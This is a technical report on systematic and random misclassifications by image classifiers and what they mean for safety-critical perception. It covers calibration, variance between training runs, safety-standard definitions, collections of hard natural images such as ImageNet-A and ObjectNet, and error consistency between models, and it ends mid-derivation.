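# Systematic and random errors of image classifiers, and what they mean for safety-critical perception

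## What counts as a systematic and a random misclassification

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "bicycle" or "dog". Developers build one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, rather than by writing rules for telling objects apart. They adjust the parameters until the network correctly labels most of a set of photographs that people have already labelled. Engineers use these networks in software that analyses X-rays and in the perception systems of cars and aircraft, which turn camera images into a description of the surroundings.

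A misclassification is a wrong label. Some are understandable because the photograph is blurred or ambiguous, but a network can also give a very high score to the wrong label when the object is ordinary and in plain view. What engineers can do about such errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the errors are scattered, the network will often classify a second image of the same object correctly, and the average error rate describes the danger fairly well. Errors concentrated on one kind of object or weather tend to recur in the second image, and the average doesn't show where the danger is. These two cases are usually called "random" and "systematic", but statisticians, machine-learning researchers and safety engineers use both words in different ways.

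### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. A small picture of 32 by 32 pixels therefore amounts to 3,072 numbers. The network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear rule to the results, and the last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each label on the list. A formula called softmax, which *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (2024) gives as the standard last step, then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

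score for label k = exp(logit of k) / (sum of exp(logit) over all labels)

Suppose there are three labels, and the logits are 4.0 for "stop sign", 1.5 for "yield sign" and 0.5 for "billboard". The exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, so the scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, "stop sign", and that score, 0.90, is its confidence. Because the scores must add up to 1, a picture of something not on the list still receives a label and a confidence.

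The formula does not guarantee that labels given with a confidence of 0.90 are right nine times in ten. A classifier whose confidence does match its accuracy is called calibrated. Most later work uses the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which requires that, for every confidence level c, a share c of the labels given with that confidence is correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten images that each receive a confidence of 0.7. The classifier meets the definition at that level if seven of the ten labels are correct, but not if only four are. Since real collections are finite, researchers sort images into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images. The result is the expected calibration error. *Revisiting the Calibration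 of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some accurate classifiers do well by this measure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Calibration is a property of groups of labels. A calibrated classifier is wrong on 10% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence, but the definition does not specify which labels those are.

### What has to vary for an error to be random

Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, that a trained network is deterministic if it does not keep learning in use. It gives identical pixels the same label every time, right or wrong, so 98% accuracy does not mean a 2% chance of error each time the classifier sees a given image. There are small exceptions in practice, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and a difference in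 the last digit can change the label when two labels are nearly tied. An error can therefore be called "random" only with respect to something that varies from one occasion to another. There are three candidates: the training run, the sample of images, and the small differences between images that look the same.

Training starts from random parameter values, and the software shuffles the photographs and randomly flips or shifts them. A number called the seed fixes all these choices, and a different seed produces a different network. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained one small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, changing only the seed. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures, but they classified one picture correctly in only 36.2% of the runs and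 another in 60.7%. They classified both correctly in 21.83% of the runs, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. Only five pairs of pictures in the test set departed from independence by more than 2%.

For pictures like these two, chance in the training run determines whether the network classifies them correctly, but it hardly affects the network's overall quality. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) had reported that seeds scoring far above or below the average are surprisingly easy to find. Jordan split the test collection into halves to check whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The best quarter of the runs on one half did only 0.02% better than average on the other. He estimated the standard deviation of the true error rate between runs at 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.149 on the test collection.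 Retraining therefore changes which pictures are misclassified but leaves their number nearly the same. Changing a single bit of the starting parameters is enough to cause this variation, according to earlier work cited in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024).

The independence that Jordan found is relative to each picture's own average error rate. If every picture in some group had an average error rate of 80%, the errors could still be independent from run to run, even though every one of the 60,000 networks would do very badly on that group. His finding shows that the random variation around the average error rates has little structure, but it doesn't rule out patterns in the rates themselves.

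The sample of images can vary while the network stays fixed. Testers draw 10,000 images, and another draw would contain a different number of the ones that the network gets wrong. With a true error rate of 2%, the count will be about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. Pai defines the failure probability of a network on this basis. Take every possible input, keep those that the network labels wrongly, and add up the probabilities with which those inputs occur:

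P(failure) = sum, over all inputs x that the network gets wrong, of P(x)

In this formula, only the inputs are random. For any possible image, the network is either always right or always wrong.

Two successive video frames can look identical to a person but differ by sensor noise and a slight movement of the camera. Where the network's logits for two labels are nearly equal, this tiny difference can reverse their order, so the label flickers in a way that looks random. Classifying another frame may well correct such an error. It does not help with errors that come from the randomness of training, because the network in a car comes from a single training run and its weights stay the same from frame to frame.

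In this report, an error counts as random when no known property of the input predicts it and when retraining the classifier or slightly changing the image makes it appear or disappear. If someone later finds a property that predicts the error, it counts as systematic.

### Three senses of "systematic"

In machine learning, "systematic" most often describes errors concentrated in a slice, which is a group of images that share a describable property, such as "bicycles seen from behind at night". *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) defines a systematic failure as a much higher error rate for images with some attribute than for images with the same true label but without that attribute. Liu and colleagues produced such failures on purpose to test a method for finding them. For example, they trained a chest X-ray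 classifier to recognise enlarged hearts on data in which only 2% of the positive images were side views, which made side views the weak slice. The definition doesn't specify how much higher the error rate must be, but their experiments used a minimum accuracy gap of 10%. A more serious problem is that any set of errors shares some property if one can invent the property afterwards, so the property has to be described before the errors are counted, or the pattern has to hold on new images.

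An error can also be called systematic because it repeats across models. If ten independently trained networks are all scored as wrong on the same image, chance differences between training runs cannot explain it. The cause probably lies in the image, the training data or something the networks have in common, but the repetition alone does not show which. The networks may even be right, since an incorrect label in the test set would produce the same result.

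Safety engineers distinguished systematic from random failures long before cars used neural networks. They work from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) reproduces the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or the like can eliminate such a failure. *Random Hardware Failure*, an entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time through some mechanism of degradation in the hardware. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes a loss of sensitivity in a self-driving car's photodetector as a random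 hardware failure and a firmware crash in a sensor as a systematic one. A note in *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, adds that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when the right conditions are met.

Morgan (2018) objected to both definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Morgan argued that a stray particle of light flipping a bit in memory is a random event but hardly "degradation", and asked how documenting a failure could eliminate it. The definitions still have a clear consequence for software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes the standard position that software failures are systematic, and that measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that cause them.

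In this sense, every error of a trained classifier is systematic. The cause lies in the parameters, the same pixels reproduce the error, and only retraining or redesign removes it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) claims instead that machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and therefore suffer from random errors as well. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because chance affects the data collection, the training and the inputs the classifier receives in use, but a network with fixed parameters is as deterministic as any other software. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that systematic faults are likely to remain in such a component and that techniques exist for estimating how often the inputs will activate them, so it makes sense to set a target for that probability.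 ISO (2022) concedes that the performance limits of perception systems could be read as systematic faults, but covers them in a separate standard, ISO 21448, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has since supplemented with a specification for AI.

Jordan's CIFAR-10 picture with the 36.2% success rate shows that an error can be systematic in one of the three senses but not the other two. If a network gets this picture wrong, the error is systematic to a safety engineer, because that network will mislabel the picture every time. But the error does not repeat reliably across models, since more than a third of the other runs get the picture right, and no known property places the picture in a weak slice. Calling errors systematic because one network repeats them on the same picture therefore gives no reason to expect the next picture of the same kind to fail.

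### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose testers run two classifiers, A and B, on the same 10,000 road pictures, 250 of which show snow-covered stop signs. Each classifier makes 200 errors, so both are 98% accurate. Classifier A's errors are spread evenly across the pictures, so it gets about 5 of the 250 snowy signs wrong. All 200 of classifier B's errors are on snowy signs, so its error rate is 80% on those pictures and zero on the other 9,750.

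Accuracy does not distinguish the two classifiers, and calibration may not either. If both attach a confidence of 0.98 to every label, both are perfectly calibrated on this collection, although B is right on only one snowy stop sign in five. Counting the errors inside the slice does distinguish them. If B's errors had nothing to do with snow, the slice would contain about 5 of them, give or take 2. It contains 200, far more than chance would plausibly produce. But to make this count, someone must have thought of snow, collected enough pictures of it and marked them as such.

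Which classifier is safer depends on the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, that a system receives in use. It corresponds to P(x) in Pai's formula. If snowy stop signs make up 0.1% of the inputs, B has an error rate of 0.08%, far below A's 2%. If they make up 10%, as they might in a hard winter, B's rate is 8% and A's is still 2%. The two rates are equal at 2.5%, the share in the test collection. These rates weight all errors equally, though overlooking a stop sign can be far more dangerous than confusing two kinds of tree.

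Distribution shift is a difference between the deployment distribution and the data that developers used for training or testing. In the snow example, the same kinds of image occur at new rates, so anyone who knows the error rate of each slice can recompute the total. Shift can also introduce kinds of image that the test collection never contained, for which no error rate has been measured. Random differences between training runs also affect the error rate more on such images. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of a standard network on ImageNet and estimated that their true error rates on ordinary ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points. On sketches of the same objects, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, for reasons he could not explain. With that spread, a group of 50 copies contains, on average, a pair whose error rates differ by more than one percentage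 point.

Manufacturers limit shift by stating a system's operational design domain, which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions may concern place, time or environment. A manufacturer could exclude snow from the domain of a car with classifier B, but that would help only if the car or its driver recognised snow reliably and acted on it. The domain also differs from the deployment distribution, because a list of permitted conditions need not specify how often each occurs. Pai therefore counts a careful description of the input probabilities among the key requirements for defining the domain. For example, a car that is permitted to drive in snow can stay within its domain and still meet far more snow in January than its testers assumed.

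The weak slices of a real classifier are not known in advance, so several questions have to be answered with evidence. The first is whether errors on ordinary photographs concentrate on properties that people can name, and whether those properties still predict errors on new images. The second is whether networks that differ in design and training data fail on the same pictures, as they would if the pictures were at fault, or on different ones. The third is whether the cause is a visible cue, such as a background, or a pattern too faint for people to notice, because the repairs would differ. Anyone who has to approve a car or an aircraft also needs to know how closely an error rate on a test collection matches the rate on the road or the runway, and how often a wrong label there leads to harm.

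## Collections of ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong

Several research groups have collected images of common objects that people recognise easily but image classifiers get wrong. The best known collection, ImageNet-A, consists of natural adversarial examples, which are unmodified photographs selected because a classifier mislabels them. The term alludes to adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker computes to make a classifier mislabel an image. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI could help make it more hacker proof* (2019), researchers at Google Brain and Princeton objected in 2018 that work on such perturbations was too theoretical, since a real attacker would more likely use an entirely different photograph. Their objection prompted Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, to look for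 unmodified photographs that fool a classifier.

### The construction of ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels so that any confusion among them would be egregious. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals less about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. The researchers avoided objects whose appearance had changed since 2012 (such as the iPod), labels that often describe a background ("valley"), and labels that tend to overlap ("eraser" and "pencil case").

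Next they downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. They relied on the labels and tags that the sites' users had supplied. ImageNet's own test photographs were too few, because for some labels none would have passed the next step.

That step filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, both trained on ImageNet. One was trained further on the 200 labels, while the other discarded its logits for the remaining 800. Each version classified ten differently cropped copies of every photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted a photograph if either version labeled any crop correctly or gave the true label a score above 15%.

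Among the photographs that remained, some confusions, such as between Persian cat and lynx, were much more common than others. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted variety, so they kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the labels picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the listed objects. The work took several months and produced a collection of 7,500 photographs.

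For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, and the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452. The students chose 80 of these, though with more time they could have chosen hundreds more.

DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs in ImageNet-A, labels 2.16% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of ImageNet's own photographs of the same 200 kinds of object correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students are right on about 90% of ImageNet-A. The classifiers' mistakes can look bizarre to a person. MIT Technology Review mentions a squirrel that common systems label "sea lion" and a dragonfly that they label "manhole cover". The label for a swimming alligator changed erratically across different frames, and the wrong answers included "cliff",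 "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

The filter for ImageNet-A selected photographs for which the network gave the true label a low score. Writers often describe the resulting errors as confident, but the filter did not require confidence. Suppose a network gives "dragonfly", the true label, a score of 0.10 and "manhole cover" 0.12, and spreads the remaining 0.78 thinly over the other 198 labels. The photograph passes, although the network's confidence in its answer is only 0.12. A dragonfly photograph that the network labels "manhole cover" with a confidence of 0.99 also passes. You therefore can't tell from a photograph's inclusion in ImageNet-A how confident the network was. The same researchers did select for high confidence in a companion collection, ImageNet-O, but it shows objects that are not on the classifier's list.

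### What the filter does to the score

DenseNet-121's 98% error rate on ImageNet-A depends on how thoroughly the collectors searched for photographs that classifiers get wrong and how strict their filter was, so it doesn't estimate how often the network errs on ordinary photographs in general. Suppose almost every network misclassifies the same one in a thousand photographs. Those photographs add only 0.1 percentage points to a network's overall error rate, but a search of a million photographs would find about a thousand of them, and almost any network tested on that thousand would score near zero.

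Selection also affected the human score. The students kept photographs they found clear, so high human accuracy was to be expected. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that two networks failed on and people could recognise, which makes the gap between people and networks about as large as the source material allows.

These photographs were selected because ResNet-50 got them wrong, so the scores of other networks are more informative. If the errors were accidents of one training run, a network from another run would label most of the photographs correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17%. AlexNet, a much older design, scored 1.77%, and VGG-16 scored 2.63%. Guessing among 200 labels would give 0.5%. So these errors are not random in the sense of depending on the seed. The filter made this outcome more likely, because each photograph could be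 dropped on any of twenty tests, ten crops for each of two networks. A picture like the one in Jordan's experiment that more than a third of his networks got right would seldom survive. ImageNet-A therefore shows that many networks misclassify the same clear photographs, but it does not show what share of all errors are of this kind.

ImageNet-A is poorly suited to measuring how concentrated a classifier's errors are, because a cap limited its shortlist to 15 photographs per wrong label within each class. For dragonflies, the cap removed 7,473 of the 8,925 photographs that had passed the first filter, or 84%. The remaining 1,452 must include at least 97 different wrong labels, since no label could account for more than 15. The errors on dragonflies were therefore both concentrated and scattered, with a few confusions recurring very often and many others occurring a handful of times.

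About 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed the first filter. This share is a better estimate of the error rate than 98%, because it refers to everything that Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded. It is still biased downward, because the filter gave the network twenty attempts per photograph and an ordinary test gives it one. But the download must also have included photographs with mistaken tags and some in which a person couldn't make out the dragonfly either, and these push the estimate up. The error rate of ResNet-50 on clear dragonfly photographs could therefore be above or below 11%, though it is far from 98%.

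Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to remove these errors by training a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, but its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. This training should have helped if the photographs shared some simple property that a network could learn to allow for. However, the test is weak because it provided only about 30 photographs per label. Pasting parts of one training picture into another raised accuracy to 7.3%, and pre-training on a collection about ten times the size of ImageNet raised it to 11.4%. The best network they tested, DeiT-base, reached 28.2%. These results cover networks up to 2021.

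### Household objects photographed to order

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* without using a classifier to filter the photographs. They argued that photographs on the internet are biased because people share pictures they like, with objects in typical places and positions. They paid 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app specified an object, such as a chair or a teapot, and randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the screen showed how to turn the object. The workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object.

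About 23% of the photographs submitted for ObjectNet showed a screen instead of a real object. Barbu and colleagues deleted these partly because models recognise them very easily, so ObjectNet involves some selection against classifiers. But they told the people who checked the photographs to be permissive, and they kept views that were hard even for humans.

Of the 313 kinds of object, 113 are also on ImageNet's list. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks dating from 2012 to 2018 on these, and all scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs of the same kinds of object. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, labelled 29% correctly. Its accuracy was 60 to 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, but below 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates. In a preliminary test, seven people reached around 95%. Their task was somewhat easier, because they had to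 say which objects were present in the scene, while the network had to give the one expected label.

Two later papers question the size of the drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that Barbu and colleagues tested the networks on whole, cluttered scenes with several objects rather than on the object alone. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) agrees and concludes that this alone could explain the drop, because the networks had learned from pictures of individual objects. Barbu and colleagues instead describe their photographs as largely centred on the object, which is rarely obstructed and often has little clutter around it. Each description probably fits some of the photographs. If a photograph labelled "plate" also shows a mug and the network answers "mug", counting this as an error exaggerates how poorly the network recognizes objects.

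Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three factors they varied (room, rotation and camera angle). For each kind of object, they ranked the settings of each factor by accuracy, then averaged over all objects. The best and worst settings differed by about 20 percentage points for rotation and 15 each for room and camera angle. When they counted only the better-performing settings, accuracy returned to nearly the ImageNet level.

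This evidence is weaker than it looks, because choosing the best and worst conditions after seeing the results produces a gap even when the conditions make no difference. The 113 kinds of object have 18,574 photographs, or about 41 per object and room. If every object had a 29% success rate under all conditions, chance alone would put the best and worst of four rooms nearly 15 points apart on average, and the best and worst of three camera angles about 10 points apart. Real success rates differ between objects, which makes the gaps expected from chance somewhat smaller, but the reported gap for rooms could still be mostly chance. Determining how much the background matters requires experiments that change the background and leave the object alone.

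Further training helped more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-A. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs of the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per kind, to 45% with 16, and to 50% with 64. At least part of the failure therefore follows a pattern that a network can learn from examples.

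ObjectNet's error rate isn't a deployment error rate either. Its designers chose each rotation with equal probability, so upside-down chairs are about as common as upright ones in ObjectNet but less common in most homes.

### A school bus from every angle

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, varied the position of objects even more widely by rendering detailed 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 objects found near roads, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. To check that the graphics were good enough, they first rendered the objects from ordinary viewpoints. The network Inception-v3 labelled 83% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's real photographs. They then rotated each object at random, placed it anywhere in the camera's view and at many distances, and rendered it against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3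 was right in only 3.09% of these poses.

This figure, like the one for ImageNet-A, depends on what the testers chose to count. A random pose can show the underside of a bus or a bus so far away that it fills few pixels, and a road camera will rarely capture such views. Correct answers were concentrated at short distances. Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs of unusual poses on the internet, such as a school bus lying overturned, that the network got wrong. Small changes to a pose that the network got right were often enough to produce a wrong label, and a turn of about 8 degrees or a shift of 2 pixels could be sufficient.

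Anyone can describe an object's pose before seeing the network's answer, and pose predicts failure well. In one comparison of 15 four-wheeled vehicles, the network misclassified all 15 in 83% of the sampled poses. These errors are systematic by this report's definition. The wrong labels are much harder to predict. Across the 30 objects, Inception-v3 gave 990 of its 1,000 possible labels at least once. An engineer could therefore expect a tilted bus to cause an error without knowing which label the network will give it.

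Most of these errors had low confidence. The median was 0.21 for wrong labels, compared with 0.41 for right ones. But errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 occurred throughout the range of poses.

To find out whether other networks shared the failures, Alcorn and colleagues tested AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. AlexNet's error rate is weak evidence of shared failures, because AlexNet also got 99.67% of randomly chosen poses wrong, which left almost no room for the rate to rise. The wrong labels are better evidence, since AlexNet's label matched Inception-v3's in 10.1% of its errors and ResNet-50's matched in 27.7%. Wrong labels picked evenly from the list would have matched about once in a thousand.

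Alcorn and colleagues also added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training pictures. AlexNet's error rate then fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on random poses of those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven objects held out of training. A developer who finds a kind of image that a classifier often gets wrong, and trains it on examples of that kind, may therefore fix the errors on those examples but leave most of the others.

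### Confident errors by object detectors

Cars and robots need more than one label per picture. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives every box a label and a confidence. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a collection like ImageNet-A for detectors but, unlike ImageNet-A, selected pictures for confidence in the wrong answer. They ran EfficientDet-D7, then one of the most accurate detectors, on photographs from the training part of OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million pictures in which people have marked objects with boxes. They kept every picture on which the detector made at least one apparent error with a confidence above 0.8, either by drawing a box where nobody had marked an object or by giving a marked object the wrong label.

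This produced 43,860 pictures. For each one, five people checked whether the detector was really wrong and whether the object was easy to recognise, without blur or obstruction. Only 7,934 pictures (18%) passed. The rest either showed unclear objects or were not errors, partly because OpenImages annotators do not mark every object in a picture. An automatic count of confident errors would therefore have been several times too high.

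The remaining errors include a shark that the detector EfficientDet-D7 labelled as an aeroplane, a coin labelled as a clock, a moth as an umbrella, a rhinoceros as an elephant and a car as a motorcycle. In each case the two things look alike in some respect, such as outline or texture. But EfficientDet-D7 had learned only the 80 kinds of object in the MSCOCO dataset, which include cars and motorcycles but not sharks, coins, moths or rhinoceroses. It could have been right about those four only by drawing no box around them, so only the car was a confusion between two kinds of object it had learned.

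Researchers score detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the marked objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. EfficientDet-D7 fell from 53.4 on ordinary MSCOCO pictures to 13.6 on Natural Adversarial Objects. Its score rose to 26.6 when Lau and colleagues stopped counting detections of unlisted objects as errors, so those detections account for about a third of the drop. Scores also fell for detectors that were not used to select the pictures, from 39.2 to 11.1 for RetinaNet and from 37.9 to 15.2 for Mask R-CNN.

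Lau and colleagues reported the size of their source, so one can also estimate how rare such pictures are. If they ran the detector on all 1.9 million pictures, they found a confident error on a clearly recognisable object in about one picture in 240. That rate holds only for OpenImages, which contains 600 kinds of object, many of which the detector never learned. It is still more useful for safety than the drop from 53.4 to 13.6, because it relates the errors to the pictures that the detector got right.

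### Scores in 2026

Newer networks do far better on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. In *MoE-ViE*, a paper from Meta, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. These encoders learned from billions of captioned pictures instead of ImageNet's labels. To classify a photograph, the software compares it with a short text for each label and picks the closest match. The table compares their results with the older ones. "Base" and "large" are network sizes, and the large MoE-ViE is a version from the paper's design tests.

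| Network | Correct on ImageNet-A | Correct on ObjectNet | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | – | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 29% | Hendrycks and colleagues; Barbu and colleagues |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | – | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2, base | 55.0% | 73.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PE-core, base | 62.4% | 71.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MoE-ViE, base | 68.0% | 74.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
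| MoE-ViE, large | 75.4% | 76.5% | Zhang and colleagues |

The large MoE-ViE still misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet-A, compared with an estimated 10% for people. It is not the best classifier of 2026, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a bigger one, and larger networks do much better on this collection. Claims from 2019 that image classifiers fail on nearly all such photographs are out of date.

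SigLIP 2 scores higher than PE-core on ObjectNet but more than seven points lower on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, while ObjectNet shows household objects in random positions. The two collections evidently test different abilities, so a score on one can't substitute for a score on the other.

Some of the improvement may not be real, because ImageNet-A's photographs come from public websites and copies of them could be among the billions of pictures that the newer encoders learned from. Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet photograph so that people could tell if test pictures had leaked into a training collection. Testers remove the border before using the photographs.

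Higher scores on ImageNet-A also do not show that the new networks have few natural adversarial examples of their own. The collection holds photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, and a network that classifies most of these correctly may fail on others that ResNet-50 got right. If someone repeated the procedure with a 2026 encoder as the filter, that encoder would score close to zero on the new collection, as long as it makes any errors at all. Its score would therefore be of little use for measuring progress. The number of photographs the collectors had to examine for each one they kept would be more useful.

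## Whether different models fail on the same images

Nearly every older network fails on ImageNet-A, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose its photographs because a network had already failed on them. To measure how much classifiers' errors overlap in general, researchers run two classifiers on the same images and count how often both are right or both are wrong. This count can mislead, because two classifiers that are each right on 99% of the images agree on at least 98% of them, even if they never fail on the same image.

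### Agreement beyond what accuracy produces

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic they call error consistency. It starts from the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. The next step is to work out how much agreement two classifiers with accuracies p1 and p2 would reach if their errors were independent:

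c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

The first product is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency is the excess over this value, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to measure agreement between two people answering the same questions, can also measure whether two classifiers fail on the same images. A κ of 0 means the classifiers agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. A negative κ means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

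Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of the images and both wrong on 6%. Each is wrong alone on another 4%, so both are right on 86%, and the observed agreement c_obs is 0.86 + 0.06 = 0.92. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Error consistency is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

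On a small set of images, κ can differ from zero by chance. For two equally accurate classifiers with independent errors, its standard deviation is about 1 over the square root of the number of images, or 0.08 for 160 images. A difference in accuracy limits κ, because c_obs cannot exceed 1 minus that difference. If one classifier is right on 95% of the images and the other on 75%, κ is at most 0.27. It reaches that value only if the better classifier never fails on an image that the worse one gets right.

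### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues used pictures and human answers from an earlier experiment with 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. The pictures were altered photographs, since people and networks make too few errors on ordinary ones to compare. The set contained 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked a category. Sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, Inception-v3 and several versions of ResNet, classified the same pictures.

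In all three experiments, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ between two people was 0.331, while κ was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network that has feedback connections and was modelled on the visual cortex. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the line drawings, although the two networks differ in family and depth. They classified 24% and 20% of the drawings correctly, so this κ means they agreed on about 149 of the 160 drawings, compared with 105 expected by chance. Networks from the same family agreed somewhat more on average, but agreement was high between families too.

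Part of this agreement could come from networks overusing the same label. If two networks call most line drawings "knife", both will be right on the knives and wrong on nearly everything else, so κ will be high even if neither has learned much about line drawings.

Networks and people agreed very little on the line drawings and the cue-conflict pictures. On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks and people very likely use different strategies to recognise objects.

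The limit on κ weakens this conclusion. People named the shape in cue-conflict pictures correctly about 78% of the time, and ResNet-50 18% of the time. With accuracies so far apart, the average κ could hardly have exceeded 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and the networks 23%, which puts the maximum at about 0.08. The networks' low accuracy would therefore have kept κ near zero even if the few pictures they got right were the ones people found easiest. On the silhouettes, where the networks did better, those with higher ImageNet accuracy had higher κ with people.

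Ordinary ImageNet photographs avoid this problem, because people and networks each classified about 96% of them correctly. The more accurate networks agreed less with people on these photographs. However, only two people took part, and such high accuracy left few errors to compare.

### Agreement on ordinary photographs

Line drawings and silhouettes look different from the photographs these networks learned from, so high agreement on them may not carry over to photographs. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, had already compared classifiers on ImageNet photographs. They showed that when researchers test one network after another on the same photographs and keep those that score best, similarity between the networks lets the test set stay useful for longer.

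*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that agreement between models on ImageNet was about 0.25 above the value for independent errors. For two networks that are both 75% accurate, that value (c_exp) is 0.625, so agreement would be about 0.875 and κ about 0.67.

The same paper compared 66 ImageNet networks in pairs and measured how often the less accurate network is right where the more accurate one is wrong. For networks with accuracies of 70% and 75%, this would happen on 17.5% of the photographs if their errors were independent. It happens on only 5% if the two networks are both right or both wrong 25 percentage points more often than independence predicts. The better network then gets right nearly everything that the worse one does, which limits the worse one's value as a safeguard.

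### Errors shared between training runs

Networks that differ only in the random seed share the same design, training data and labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of chance in training. Jordan's 60,000 networks erred almost independently once he took account of each picture's own success rate, yet two of them can still have a high κ. Suppose a share r of the runs gets a certain picture right. Two runs then agree on it with probability r² + (1 − r)². After averaging over all pictures and subtracting c_exp, only the variation between pictures remains:

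κ = (variance of r across pictures) / (p(1 − p))

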